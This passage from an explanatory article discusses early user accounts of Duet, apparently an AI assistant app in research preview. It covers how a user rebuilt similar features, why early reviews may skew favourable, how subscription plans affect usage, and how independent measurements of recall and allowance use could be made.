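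Vonk relies mainly on Cowork's scheduled tasks, which run in the cloud without the user. Sub-agents each handle part of the larger job. A subscriber still on the waitlist could more simply schedule a 7 a.m. task that reads the inbox and calendar and lists what needs an answer that day. This would imitate the morning brief fairly well. It wouldn't send an unscheduled message at 2 p.m., although the user could schedule a second check.

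fig.blue and Vonk agree on an interesting point here, even though only one of them has used the app. Nathan thinks a programmer could put together something similar with existing tools and some effort, and Vonk set out to do it. For people with their skills, Duet's advantage is mainly convenience. The café owner is unlikely to spend a weekend connecting sub-agents, so for that person the convenience may be the whole value of the product.

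Vonk also describes Duet's channels as sharing one memory, which would make it even harder to keep two clients' work apart. But Vonk relied on published descriptions, so someone who has used Duet with two real clients still needs to confirm this.

### Why the early accounts may be too favourable

Anyone who reviews Duet in its first weeks has to live in the US, pay for Claude and get an invitation from the waitlist. These reviewers are likely to be enthusiastic about AI and to already have plenty of memory and connected apps set up in Claude. Duet should work better for them than for a new subscriber with an empty account.

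Published reports can misrepresent users' opinions just because some users are more likely to write than others. Suppose Anthropic has admitted 1,000 people, of whom half like Duet and half are disappointed. If 2% of the pleased users write about it but only 0.4% of the disappointed ones do, readers will find 10 favourable posts and 2 unfavourable ones, even though opinion is evenly divided.

Reviews of many products skew negative because angry customers are more likely to write them. But Duet costs subscribers nothing extra during the preview, so disappointed users have lost little and can just mute it. Detailed complaints may become more common if Anthropic starts to charge for it.

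Differences in subscription plan could also explain some disagreements between users. Nathan doesn't complain about usage limits, but doesn't name a plan. The Max plan has five times the allowance of Pro, so a Max subscriber might never notice the usage from background checks that a Pro subscriber would notice within days.

The date and length of access matter too. Anthropic can change a research preview at any time, and may already have fixed the glitches that Nathan found in October. Some problems should appear only after a month or two, because a user in the first week has no old instructions for Duet to misapply and hasn't had time to become careless about approvals.

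### No independent measurements yet

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of Duet with measured results. The benchmark scores for Opus 5.5 cover only the model, not the connectors, memory, timed checks and approval rules that the app adds, each of which can make the results better or worse.

Invited users could supply some of the missing figures without special equipment. For instance, a user could measure how much of their allowance the background checks use by sending Duet nothing for a day, not using Claude for anything else, and comparing the allowance left in the morning and at night. A Pro subscriber and a Max subscriber with similar connected accounts could then compare results.

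One user's two-week test covers too few important items to measure how many Duet misses, so more people would need to run it. If 20 users ran the test and Duet caught 100 of their 120 important items, its recall would be 83%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 89%. The uncertainty would be somewhat larger than that, because items from the same inbox tend to be similar. The group should also include bookkeepers and shop owners, since 20 programmers would mostly repeat what Nathan has already described.

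Anthropic is in the best position to measure Duet because it can count how often users refuse an approval request or ignore a brief. It has published the approval rate for Claude Code, but no comparable figure for Duet.
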